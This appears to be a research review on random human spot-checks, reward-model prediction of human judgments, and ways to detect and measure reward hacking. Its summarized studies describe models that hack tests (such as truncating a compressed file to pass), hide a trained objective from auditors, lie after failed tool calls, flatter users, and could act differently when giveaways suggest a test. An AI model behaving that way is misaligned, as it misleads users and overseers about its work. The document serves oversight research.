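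Developers can reuse real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, from OpenAI, describes removing identifying details from real conversations and having a new model continue them. OpenAI researchers also had five models each write a new final reply for about 100,000 public conversations. They warn that people now use chatbots differently, so old conversations may miss failures that occur today. A replay can also contain signs of its age that a model might notice, such as old dates or replies in an earlier model's style.

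### Drawing the check after the output exists

Spot-checks of real outputs avoid the problem in a simpler way, because there is no separate test to recognize. The user is real, the task is real, and nobody has yet decided whether to check the result. If $x$ is everything the model can see, $y$ is its output and $A$ is the event of an audit, then a fair draw after the output gives

$$P(A \mid x, y) = p$$

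for every $x$ and $y$. The policy can become as good as it likes at recognizing tests without learning anything about this draw. Even a model that reasons at length about hidden checks can conclude only that each output has a chance $p$ of facing one.

A staged test has no such guarantee. Suppose 5% of a model's tasks are tests, and some giveaway, such as an oddly tidy set of files, appears in 60% of the tests and 3% of the real tasks. A task with the giveaway then has a 51% chance of being a test, and a task without it has a 2.1% chance. A policy can be honest when the giveaway is present and hack when it is absent. With the LeetCode rewards and a perfect reviewer, a penalty just below −56.5 would deter hacks if every task had a 5% chance of being a test. For tasks without the giveaway, the penalty would have to be below about −138.

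The guarantee from a late draw depends on conditions that a developer can easily break. First, the model must not see anything that distinguishes the outputs that will be checked from the rest. A notice that a session is being recorded is harmless if it appears in every session, but not if it appears only in candidates for review. Second, in a long task, the reviewer must wait until the end, because stepping in halfway shows the model that the remaining steps are being observed.

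The reviewer must also see at least as much as the user does, and often more. In the booking experiment, the lie worked because the user could not see the failed tool call. A reviewer who reads only the conversation would miss the failed call too and approve the lie, however likely an audit was. A reviewer of the therapy conversations would also need to see the notes on the user to notice that the advice depended on them.

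Finally, every recognizable type of task must be open to review. This is the hardest condition to meet, since privacy rules or contracts can put some customers' data off limits. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that works where data retention is sensitive and infers that its actions are less likely to be logged. If reviewers can't see a type of task, $p$ is zero for it, and even a perfectly random sample of the other tasks will not reveal what the model does there. A developer may have to use staged tests or replays for such tasks, despite their weaknesses.

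The same condition applies to training as a whole. A lottery during training hides which outputs a reviewer will check, but not that they are training outputs. If training tasks look different from real ones, a policy could in principle learn to behave well only in training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found little sign that models in real use think about such matters. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. No confirmed case showed the model recognizing that it was in real use. But these figures count only metagaming that the models wrote down.

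Researchers need evidence from outside training to find out whether a model behaves differently there. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that this applies to every method of measuring whether models recognize tests, including probes of their internal activity, because researchers can validate such methods only with data from real use. A developer who spot-checks outputs from real use gets that data directly. The verdicts arrive too late to affect the outputs being checked, but the developer can use them in the next round of training.

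## How well can models predict human judgments, and what stays unpredictable?

The best reward models now predict about three quarters of people's everyday votes between two answers. Nobody could predict some of the votes they miss, because people disagree. Predicting what a particular person will say about something new is harder. But a policy can exploit reviewers without predicting their individual verdicts, so unpredictability protects them only in special cases, mainly when the unpredictable part concerns whether the output is true.

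### Predicting the next vote

LMArena has trained a reward model on more than five million human preferences. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this model picked the winner in votes held back from training, and compared it with a smaller public reward model.

| Type of prompt | Votes | LMArena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
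| Programming | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |

A coin toss would get 50%. The test left out ties, which probably made it easier, and the samples are small.

Reward models can score much higher on curated benchmarks than on real human preferences. *WildReward* (2026) lists two public models that score 90% and 94% on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, but 61% and 64% on a set of real human preferences.

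General-purpose models do moderately well as judges even without training on votes. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and a question, read two complete analyses by AI agents, and voted for one. Three language model judges each matched the user's vote in 66 to 67% of 500 comparisons. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that averaging several model judgments raised agreement with the voter from 67.0% to 72.5% on 4,676 Chatbot Arena votes. But *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found no such gain on 100 samples, where a majority vote of three models matched the majority of three experts 69.2% of the time, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking alone.

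Some of the judges' errors in *DSArena* followed a pattern. Users chose the report with more figures 70% of the time, compared with 57% for the judges. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. They picked the more correct one in 68 to 78% of these cases, and users picked it in 40.5%. This comparison favours the judges because they also decided which report was more correct. Still, a reward model trained on the votes could learn users' preference for charts. A policy could therefore learn to win some of the third of votes that these judges got wrong.

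When a developer gives reviewers a precise checklist to make them more consistent, their verdicts also become easier to predict. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), annotators used an explicit rubric to decide whether an answer broke a given rule. They agreed with each other 88.9% of the time and with a language model judge 86.7% of the time.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If people disagree, no predictor can be right about every vote. Suppose that each rater has the same probability $m$ of siding with the majority view, and that raters judge independently. Two raters agree if both side with the majority or both side against it, so they agree with probability

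$$A = m^2 + (1-m)^2$$

Solving for $m$ gives

$$m = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If raters agree 73% of the time, $m$ is about 0.84. Someone who knows nothing about the individual rater does best by predicting the majority view every time, which would be right in about 84% of cases.

This assumes that every comparison is equally hard. In practice some are obvious and others are toss-ups, which lowers the ceiling. In the most extreme case, raters are unanimous on 46% of comparisons and evenly split on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but the best predictor is also right only 73% of the time. The true ceiling lies somewhere between 73% and the estimate that assumes equal difficulty. If Arena voters agree 73% of the time on everyday questions, LMArena's reward model, which is 74% accurate, might be ten points short of the ceiling or already close to it.

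Raters' judgments also need to be independent. Raters who share a mood or consult the same chatbot agree more often than they would if they judged separately, so the formula sets the ceiling too high for a predictor who can't observe that shared influence.

The ceiling applies to single votes, so a model can match the majority more often than it can match one voter. In the persuasiveness test in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who chose the more persuasive of two arguments agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. The formula gives $m = 0.67$, close to the average majority share of 65.2% that the study measured. A language model matched the majority 72.0% of the time. If it did equally well on easy and hard pairs, it would match a single voter about 57% of the time, hardly more often than another person would.

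Comparing the 72.0% with the 56.0% would therefore exaggerate how well the model predicts people. A fairer test is to remove one person from the panel and compare how well that person and the model each agree with the rest. The model still did well, matching or beating the removed person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

On software tasks, people usually agree with a human panel more closely than models do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of 400 short descriptions of code changes and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On how well a description explained the reason for the change, a panel member agreed with the rest of the panel at 0.78. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 agreed with the panel at 0.60 to 0.64, below the 0.75 that GPT-4 reached in the original study.

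A model can appear to beat people on disputed items because the items were selected for human disagreement. He and colleagues selected code summaries that three raters had all scored differently for content, which was bound to make the raters' agreement with each other low. It was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo agreed with the panel at 0.41 to 0.45. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater had a similar lead. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller.

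### Predicting a particular person

Someone who knows the reviewer's tastes can exceed this ceiling, and is then limited by how consistent the reviewer is. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI voice interviewer to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. In the November 2026 version, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as each participant would.

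| What the model had to go on | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The interview didn't need to be long. Removing 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy by only 2.3 points.

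The same method failed on economic games, in which participants made choices about real money. The simulations' average error was 0.27 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21 on average, so their behaviour had a stable pattern that the model could not predict from either the interviews or the surveys.

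Simulations of particular people, often called digital twins, also struggle with unfamiliar questions. An early test of twins built from people's answers to more than 500 questions was promising: their accuracy was about 72%, or 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation.

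On a scale where 1 is perfect, the twins scored 0.748. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.746, one given no information about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins better predicted who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation between their answers and people's real answers was still only 0.20, compared with 0.15 from demographics alone.

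Part of the difference between the two studies may come from the questions. Interviews about people's lives and attitudes contain a lot that helps predict their answers to a survey on the same topics. Park and colleagues estimate that the transcripts contain the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Predicting a reviewer's verdict on an unfamiliar answer seems closer to the task in the new studies by Peng and colleagues.

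A model can also have a small average error without predicting the differences between individuals well. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models predicting people's personality scores often stayed close to general guesses about the population. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins of individual crowd workers missed their answers by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale, and by 0.97 points on the half of questions where the model was confident. The paper calls this a high degree of accuracy, but always guessing 4 would miss by an average of only 1.71 points if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, and by less if they clustered near the middle.

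Reward models designed for individual tastes have had mixed success. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports about 94% accuracy on two test sets of personal preferences, where an ordinary reward model scored below 70%. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with one answer that meets the asker's particular needs and one designed not to. Gemini-3-Flash did best, with 72 to 76% accuracy, while reward models trained for personalization scored between 49 and 68%.

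The main test in *Personalized RewardBench* gave the models no information about the asker, so even 76% accuracy does not measure how well they could use such information. Human annotators also rated the neglectful answers lower for general helpfulness (about 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.9), which may have helped the models identify them. Gemini-3-Flash wrote all the answers. Adding the asker's past questions lowered accuracy, but it recovered when another model first turned that history into a list of likely needs.

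### Why the remaining uncertainty protects so little

Training follows the average verdict, so it can reinforce a trick that raises the chance of approval only slightly. Suppose a trick raises that chance from 60% to 65%. Someone who knows these odds exactly will still mispredict about 35% of the verdicts on outputs that use the trick. But over 10,000 checks, the trick will add about 500 approvals, while random variation typically changes the total by only about 50. Over 100 checks, it would add about five, which random variation could easily hide.

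The votes in *DSArena* suggest how a policy might use such a habit. A report with one standard deviation more figures than its rival had 1.68 times the odds of winning, after adjustment for the competing models and other features of the reports. That would raise an even chance of winning to 63%. The link may not be causal, but if it is, a policy could win more votes by adding figures to every report, even for users who don't care about them.

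Models are also better at predicting populations than individuals. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 predicted how answers to opinion surveys would be distributed. About 6% of the predicted answers would have had to move to other options to match the real distribution, and only 3 to 4% on a set of new questions. The models got the direction of differences between groups right 81 to 83% of the time.

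Peng and colleagues had less success predicting averages. Their twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which is about as accurate as asking ten people. This is a poor forecast for social science, but a policy in training doesn't have to rely on forecasts, because every reward gives it information about the real average.

### When unpredictability does protect

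A new kind of task makes reviewers' judgments somewhat harder to predict, because past judgments are a poor guide to it. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that contained advertising and could call a tie. A majority vote of eight language model judges that had not been trained for the task matched the human verdict only 48 to 50% of the time. A small Qwen model trained on human preferences did better, so this protection is temporary. A policy that receives human verdicts on the new task will start to learn which answers people prefer, as a reward model would.

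The protection lasts longer when the reviewer has facts that the policy lacks. Suppose the medical policy sees only a short abstract that leaves out the dose, while the reviewer has the full trial report. If four doses are equally plausible, an invented one will be right a quarter of the time, however confident the sentence sounds. Learning the reviewer's average verdict doesn't help the policy, because the right dose changes from trial to trial. If the right dose earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, guessing earns 0.25 on average, so training will favour guessing unless honestly admitting ignorance earns more.

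This works only if the reviewer uses the facts. Wen's reviewers had the full text of the story but only three minutes per question, and they accepted many wrong answers. The users of *DSArena* supplied the data themselves but often preferred the report with better charts to the one the judges considered more correct.

Checks made long after the event can protect against persuasion even better, because the deciding fact did not exist when the policy wrote its answer. Suppose the policy states a probability $q$ that a regulator will approve a drug within a year. A year later, a reviewer looks up what happened and gives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the regulator approved the drug and $q^2$ if it did not. If the true chance of approval is 30%, the average penalty is

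$$0.3(1-q)^2 + 0.7q^2$$

This is smallest when $q = 0.3$, where it equals 0.21. Reporting 90% would raise it to 0.57. The policy can't predict the outcome, and its best response is to report the chance accurately.

Such a delay is a problem because the training run may end before the outcome is known. The method also works only for claims that can eventually be checked, and it could fail if the policy can influence the outcome. But the uncertainty here is about whether the answer is right, which gives the policy an incentive to be accurate that uncertainty about a reviewer's changing mood does not.

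### A model that acted on what it had read about its evaluator

Training can reinforce a trick only after a policy has earned reward for it, but a 2025 experiment at Anthropic showed that a model can also exploit a weakness it has only read about. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues further trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents, such as research abstracts, company memos and a food blog. The documents described 52 fictional errors of reward models. For example, reward models supposedly overrated recipes that contained chocolate and marked down answers that advised people to see a doctor.

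Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, using both examples and reinforcement learning. They removed examples in which any of the other five could have come up. After this second stage of training, the model also exploited those five far more often than before. One of the five was a supposed tendency to favor poems that end by discussing themselves.

The model also responded to reward-model errors that it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, the prompt included several news articles, one of them about reward models giving higher scores to answers with code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block.

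When Marks and colleagues left out the training on invented documents and kept the rest, the model exploited the held-out errors much less, so knowledge from those documents was an important part of the cause. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. Their model also exploited the held-out errors after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but not after training only on examples of high-scoring answers.

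The original model had also learned to hide its objective. Four teams investigated it without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. The three teams with access to the training data discovered the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, much as a spot-checker sees only its outputs. After more than 70 hours of combined work, that team had found fewer than 15% of the behaviours.

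Knowledge of human evaluators might work the same way, though neither study tested this. Marks and colleagues mention fallible human overseers as a possible source of flawed rewards. Models' training data probably includes a good deal about people's weakness for length, confidence and flattery. A policy that had come to aim at high ratings might therefore try these tricks before any reviewer had rewarded them. Changing the reviewer's standard would then protect less than the averaging argument suggests, particularly if the policy had access to the new guidelines.

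These results may not apply to human reviewers. The invented documents stated each error plainly, and the training rewarded dozens of these errors, while real knowledge about reviewers is scattered and partly contradictory. As a control, some of the news articles used in testing attributed the odd preference to mathematicians or academic reviewers instead of reward models, and the trained model acted on those preferences less often. It had learned to please reward models in particular, so the habit might not carry over to people unless human verdicts also supplied the reward, as they do in spot-checks.

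A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write documents about fictional habits of human reviewers, have the reviewers reward some of those habits during training, and see whether the model also adopts the rest.

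## Are random human checks better used to measure than to reward?

When human time is scarce, random checks are probably better used to measure a policy than to reward it. A few hundred checks can reveal that a policy is hacking, even when they are far too few to train it to stop. And if the verdicts never affect the reward, training doesn't teach the policy to exploit what reviewers miss. This advantage shrinks once developers choose models by the results, and more checks won't reveal flaws that reviewers can't recognize.

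### How many checks it takes to find a hack

Suppose a share $h$ of a policy's outputs are hacks, reviewers recognize a share $s$ of the hacks they check, and they check $n$ outputs at random. Each check finds a hack with probability $hs$, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-hs)^n$$

With $h = 1\%$ and $s = 50\%$, 300 checks find at least one hack about 78% of the time, and 600 checks about 95% of the time. The formula does not include the total number of outputs, so a sample of 600 is about as informative for ten million outputs as for 100,000.

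Unlike measurement, deterrence depends on the share of outputs checked. If a training run produces 100,000 outputs, 600 checks give an audit probability of 0.6%. With the LeetCode rewards and a reviewer who recognizes half of all hacks, the penalty for a caught hack would have to be below −996.5 for hacking to earn less reward on average than honest failure. A developer who can't use a penalty that large can still learn from the same 600 checks that something is wrong.

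A clean result is harder to interpret. If 600 checks find nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that $hs$ is below about 0.5%. That means at most 1% of outputs are hacks if $s = 50\%$, but as many as 10% could be if $s = 5\%$. The developer can estimate $s$ by planting known hacks among the outputs, though reviewers may be better at recognizing familiar hacks than new ones.

The formula also assumes that misses are independent, which they aren't when reviewers share a bias. Suppose the policy uses a single trick, and there is an even chance that every reviewer would spot it or that none would. The average $s$ is still 50%, but 600 checks now find the trick only about half the time, and 6,000 checks would do no better.

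Random checks are poor at finding rare behaviour, even with good reviewers. If one output in 10,000 is a hack and reviewers catch half of the hacks they see ($s = 50\%$), it takes about 60,000 checks to have a 95% chance of finding one. Staged tests or a targeted search suit such cases better, though the model may recognize a test.

False alarms add to the work. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of honest outputs, 600 checks at $h = 1\%$ will flag about 30 honest outputs and three real hacks, so someone has to review the flagged outputs again, carefully. When peralice skimmed the runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, the grader seemed to have bugs, but a closer reading showed that it was right. The model had described its solutions using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the difference mattered.

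### Correcting an automated judge with a random sample

Developers often want to know how frequently a model succeeds, not just whether it ever hacks. A common shortcut is to let a language model judge every output and then correct for the judge's known errors. If the judge accepts a share $P$ of all outputs, and tests on a hand-labelled sample show that it accepts a share $u$ of successes and rejects a share $v$ of failures, the corrected success rate is

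$$\frac{P+v-1}{u+v-1}$$

This works only if $u$ and $v$ are the same for the model under evaluation as in the labelled sample. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, explain why they often differ. An agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools) leaves a record of its actions, and the judge's accuracy can depend on the record's length, the type of task or the kind of failure. In one set of expert-labelled web tasks, three judges recognized 84 to 88% of successes among the shortest attempts but only 18 to 48% among the longest. Those figures come from an earlier analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun, and they don't prove that length caused the drop.

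A made-up example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose that in the labelled sample, the judge accepts 90% of successes and rejects 90% of failures. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks, but its attempts are long and winding, and the judge accepts only 60% of its successes. The judge then accepts 40% of A's attempts overall, which the formula turns into a success rate of 37.5%. Agent B succeeds on 50% of tasks in short attempts, on which the judge is as accurate as in the labelled sample. The formula correctly gives B 50%, so the worse agent comes out 12.5 points ahead. The same can happen between two checkpoints (saved versions) of one policy, since a judge often loses accuracy while a policy trains against it.

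The remedy that Ameur and colleagues recommend is to have people check a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. For $N$ outputs, the estimated success rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{p_i}\,(Y_i-m_i)\right]$$

Here $m_i$ is a prediction of whether output $i$ is a success, based on the judge's verdict and on features such as length. $R_i$ is 1 if a person checks the output and 0 if not, $p_i$ is the probability of a check, and $Y_i$ is the human verdict. Every output contributes its prediction. Each checked output also contributes the difference between the human verdict and the prediction, divided by $p_i$ (inverse-probability weighting).

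Suppose the predictions add up to 700 successes among 1,000 outputs. People check a random 100 and find eight fewer successes than predicted for those 100. Each checked output represents ten, so the estimate falls by 80, to 620 successes, or 62%.

The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the predictions are, because the random sample shows their average error. The only condition is that the prediction for an output must not use that output's human verdict. Good predictions reduce the margin of error. If the judge wrongly accepted ten of the 100 checked outputs and wrongly rejected two, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, compared with about 5 for the human checks alone.

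Ameur and colleagues tested the method on four simulated agents. With the usual correction, the estimate for one agent was off by 24.5 points on average, even though the simulation supplied the judge's exact average error rates. The correction never ranked the agents correctly in 250 repetitions, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time. With random audits, the largest average error was below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true rate 94 to 95% of the time.

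They also measured the judge's error rates separately for 48 types of attempt, defined by length, task family and amount of tool use. With 600 labelled examples the average error was 18.8 points, and with 4,800 it was still 7.7. Randomly auditing 12% of the outputs under evaluation reduced it to about 2 points. The paper doesn't report how many audits that was, so it is unclear which approach needs less human labour.

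Choosing which outputs to check matters less for measurement than for training. In the LeetCode experiments, whether the checks stopped the hacks depended on which outputs were chosen. But in one of the simulations by Ameur and colleagues, the best possible allocation of checks reduced the variance of the estimate by only about 7% compared with choosing uniformly at random. A developer can still check doubtful outputs more often, as long as every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

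A developer who looks at the results after each check and stops when they seem decisive needs wider confidence intervals. In simulated runs of 3,000 outputs, an ordinary 95% interval, recalculated after every output, contained the true rate at every step in only 54% of runs. Ameur and colleagues give a wider interval that allows for constant checking, and it contained the true rate at every step in 99.5% of runs. Like the reusable holdout, it protects against misleading chance patterns. But the guarantee covers only one frozen model, so each new checkpoint needs its own sample.

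All these results come from simulated or semi-synthetic data, and the method has not yet been shown to work on real agents with live judges. It also treats the human verdict as the truth. If a policy is right half the time, and reviewers accept all its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones, the method will give a very precise estimate of 74% accuracy. Programmers in Wen's study accepted wrong answers at that rate after the model was trained. At the 30% rate from before training, the method would have estimated 65%. The developer would see a nine-point improvement even though the policy had only learned to hide its mistakes.

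### When tests and reviewers disagree

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automated tests with human review of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. In 38% of its attempts, it passed the tests written by the original programmers. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged none ready to use.

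Four of those 15 had passed every test. One of the four still didn't do what the task required, and none included adequate tests of its own. A person would have needed an estimated 26 minutes on average to get each one ready, about a third of the time the original programmers had needed for the average task. The sample was tiny, and METR staff reviewed the work rather than people from the projects.

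The second study, METR (2026), was better designed. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the maintainers did not know who or what had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after an adjustment for inconsistency among the maintainers. They rejected some for poor style, but others because the code broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

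The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. Using their decisions as rewards would have penalized almost a third of good work. Their severity was less harmful to measurement because METR could correct for it by dividing the acceptance rate for AI changes by 68%. After this adjustment, the agents' success rate was still about 24 points higher on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

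Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers are equally strict with good changes from people and from AI models, which is close to the assumption that Ameur and colleagues warn about. Hiding the source makes equal strictness more plausible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers about changes that had already passed automated checks. For simple additions to a test suite, 79.5% said they would probably accept a human's change without further explanation, and 61.5% said so for an AI's. A spot-check that compares models with people should therefore hide who wrote each change.

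METR's agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since replaced.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *TESTJACK* that newer models still pass tests with faulty code. They used AI agents instead of people to audit 4,487 solutions that had passed the tests of five programming benchmarks. Models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 had written the solutions. An auditor looked for a requirement that the solution might violate and wrote a test for it. The test counted only if a known correct solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the task included that requirement.

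The audits found violations in 34.4% of the solutions. One task was to produce a smaller compressed file, and the official test compared only the sizes. The model passed by cutting off the end of the file, which made it impossible to decompress. On DeepSWE, a benchmark whose tests were written specially to avoid such weaknesses, 43.5% of the solutions still had violations.

On SWE-bench Verified, the auditors found violations in 7.6% of passing solutions, far below the share that METR's maintainers rejected. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different models and different standards. The auditors asked whether code did what the task required, while the maintainers asked whether they would want it in their project. A developer planning spot-checks needs to decide which question matters before interpreting the size of a gap.

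Human reviewers are sometimes less strict than automated checks. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that AI agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had accepted. Nine of them produced no significant gain or made the software slower. Many of the tests submitted with the changes also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown any improvement. The maintainers could have caught the nine failures by timing the programs before and after each change.

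A result can depend heavily on how evaluators classify suspicious successes. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts with detected cheating counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

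Some work has no automatic test to compare with. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had made much more progress on tasks with checkable answers.

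### What human and automated checks cost

A careful automated check is no longer obviously cheaper than a quick human one. Yao and colleagues spent $4,037 on a sampling version of their audit that covered 2,931 solutions, or about $1.40 per solution. That was 84.6% less than auditing every solution separately, which implies that a full audit costs about $9 per solution. A person who takes ten minutes per solution would cost the same at a wage of about $54 an hour. Slow expert review is much more expensive, because at an hour per solution it would match the full audit only at a wage of $9 an hour.

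The sampling version saved money by reusing what each audit found. It audited up to three randomly chosen solutions per task in depth. When an audit exposed a flaw, the resulting test was run on all the other solutions to that task, at almost no extra cost. This approach found 72.4% of the violations that full audits had found.

But only about half of the solutions it rejected had also been rejected by the full audits. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to vague task descriptions, where a test enforced something that the task had only implied. What human reviewers find could also be turned into automatic tests, but someone would have to make sure that each test was fair to other solutions.

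These auditors also had a known correct solution for every task. Medical summaries and advice have no such reference, so an AI auditor may share the policy's blind spots. For such work, people can check a random sample to correct an inexpensive judge.

Detection requires only modest human labour. Doing 600 checks takes 100 hours at ten minutes each, or 600 hours at an hour each. Even 600 hours is feasible for a company that spends half a million dollars at a time on human preference data.

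Human attention is already scarce in ordinary software work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 code changes that AI agents submitted to popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and other AI agents often did the recorded reviews alone. By the study's counts, people took part in the recorded review of only about 16% of all the changes, though maintainers may have read others without leaving a comment.

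### The GPT-4o update, from OpenAI's account

Human checks are of little use if nobody acts on them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for example, describes what human checks found in the April 2025 GPT-4o update and how the company overruled them, releasing an update it later withdrew.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

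Before a release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company calls spot checks or "vibe checks". Lambert reported that the evaluations and the user trial looked good, and that only some expert testers felt something was off.

Nobody identified the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it, and the testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to choose between its measurements and the testers' vague unease, and it relied on the favorable response from users in the trial. It has since called this the wrong decision.

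The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering people, encouraging their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

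Overruling the testers was an understandable mistake. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, points out that a company has perhaps hundreds of signals to consider before a release, and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine, so their success here could be partly luck.

The testers also chose their own conversations, so this was not a random sample. More checks might not have helped much. If a tenth of answers were sycophantic and reviewers recognized half of those, 60 random checks would have had a 95% chance of catching at least one. The company lacked a question about flattery on the form and a rule for what to do when people and metrics disagreed.

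OpenAI added sycophancy to its release tests. It also promised to give spot checks more weight and to block a launch on qualitative grounds even when the user trials look good.

### How measurement turns back into pressure

OpenAI used user approval twice in the GPT-4o update, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the model. The pre-release trial therefore measured a preference that training had already exploited, so its good result was poor evidence that the model was good.

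A measure kept out of training can expose reward hacking if it doesn't share the reward's flaw. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a known weakness by adding a bonus for a particular habit, such as praising one's own answer. They separately recorded the score without the bonus. In six of eight settings, the policy learned the habit, and the rewarded score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

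One policy's score on an instruction-following test fell from 31.7 to 23.7 after training with the bonus for self-praise. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 33.3. On ArenaHard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, slightly above the 10.3 from before training. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy's habits raised its scores from that evaluator. A developer who looked only at ArenaHard would have missed the decline in instruction-following.

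Even a good independent measure loses some of its independence once developers act on it. Keeping the checkpoint that reviewers like best out of ten is best-of-n selection, as with private variants on Chatbot Arena. This applies far less pressure than training does. A choice among ten carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits about the reviewers into the final model, while 600 yes-or-no verdicts used as rewards could carry up to 600. But the total grows as developers repeat such choices for every release and use the results to choose data and training methods.

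SWE-bench Verified became a standard figure in announcements of new models after its release in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, meaning that its problems had ended up in training data, and recommended a replacement. METR had warned in 2025 that steadily pushing up such scores could make reward hacking worse. Random checks of new outputs avoid this kind of contamination because the outputs didn't exist when the model was trained, but a model can still pick up the reviewers' tastes through repeated selection.

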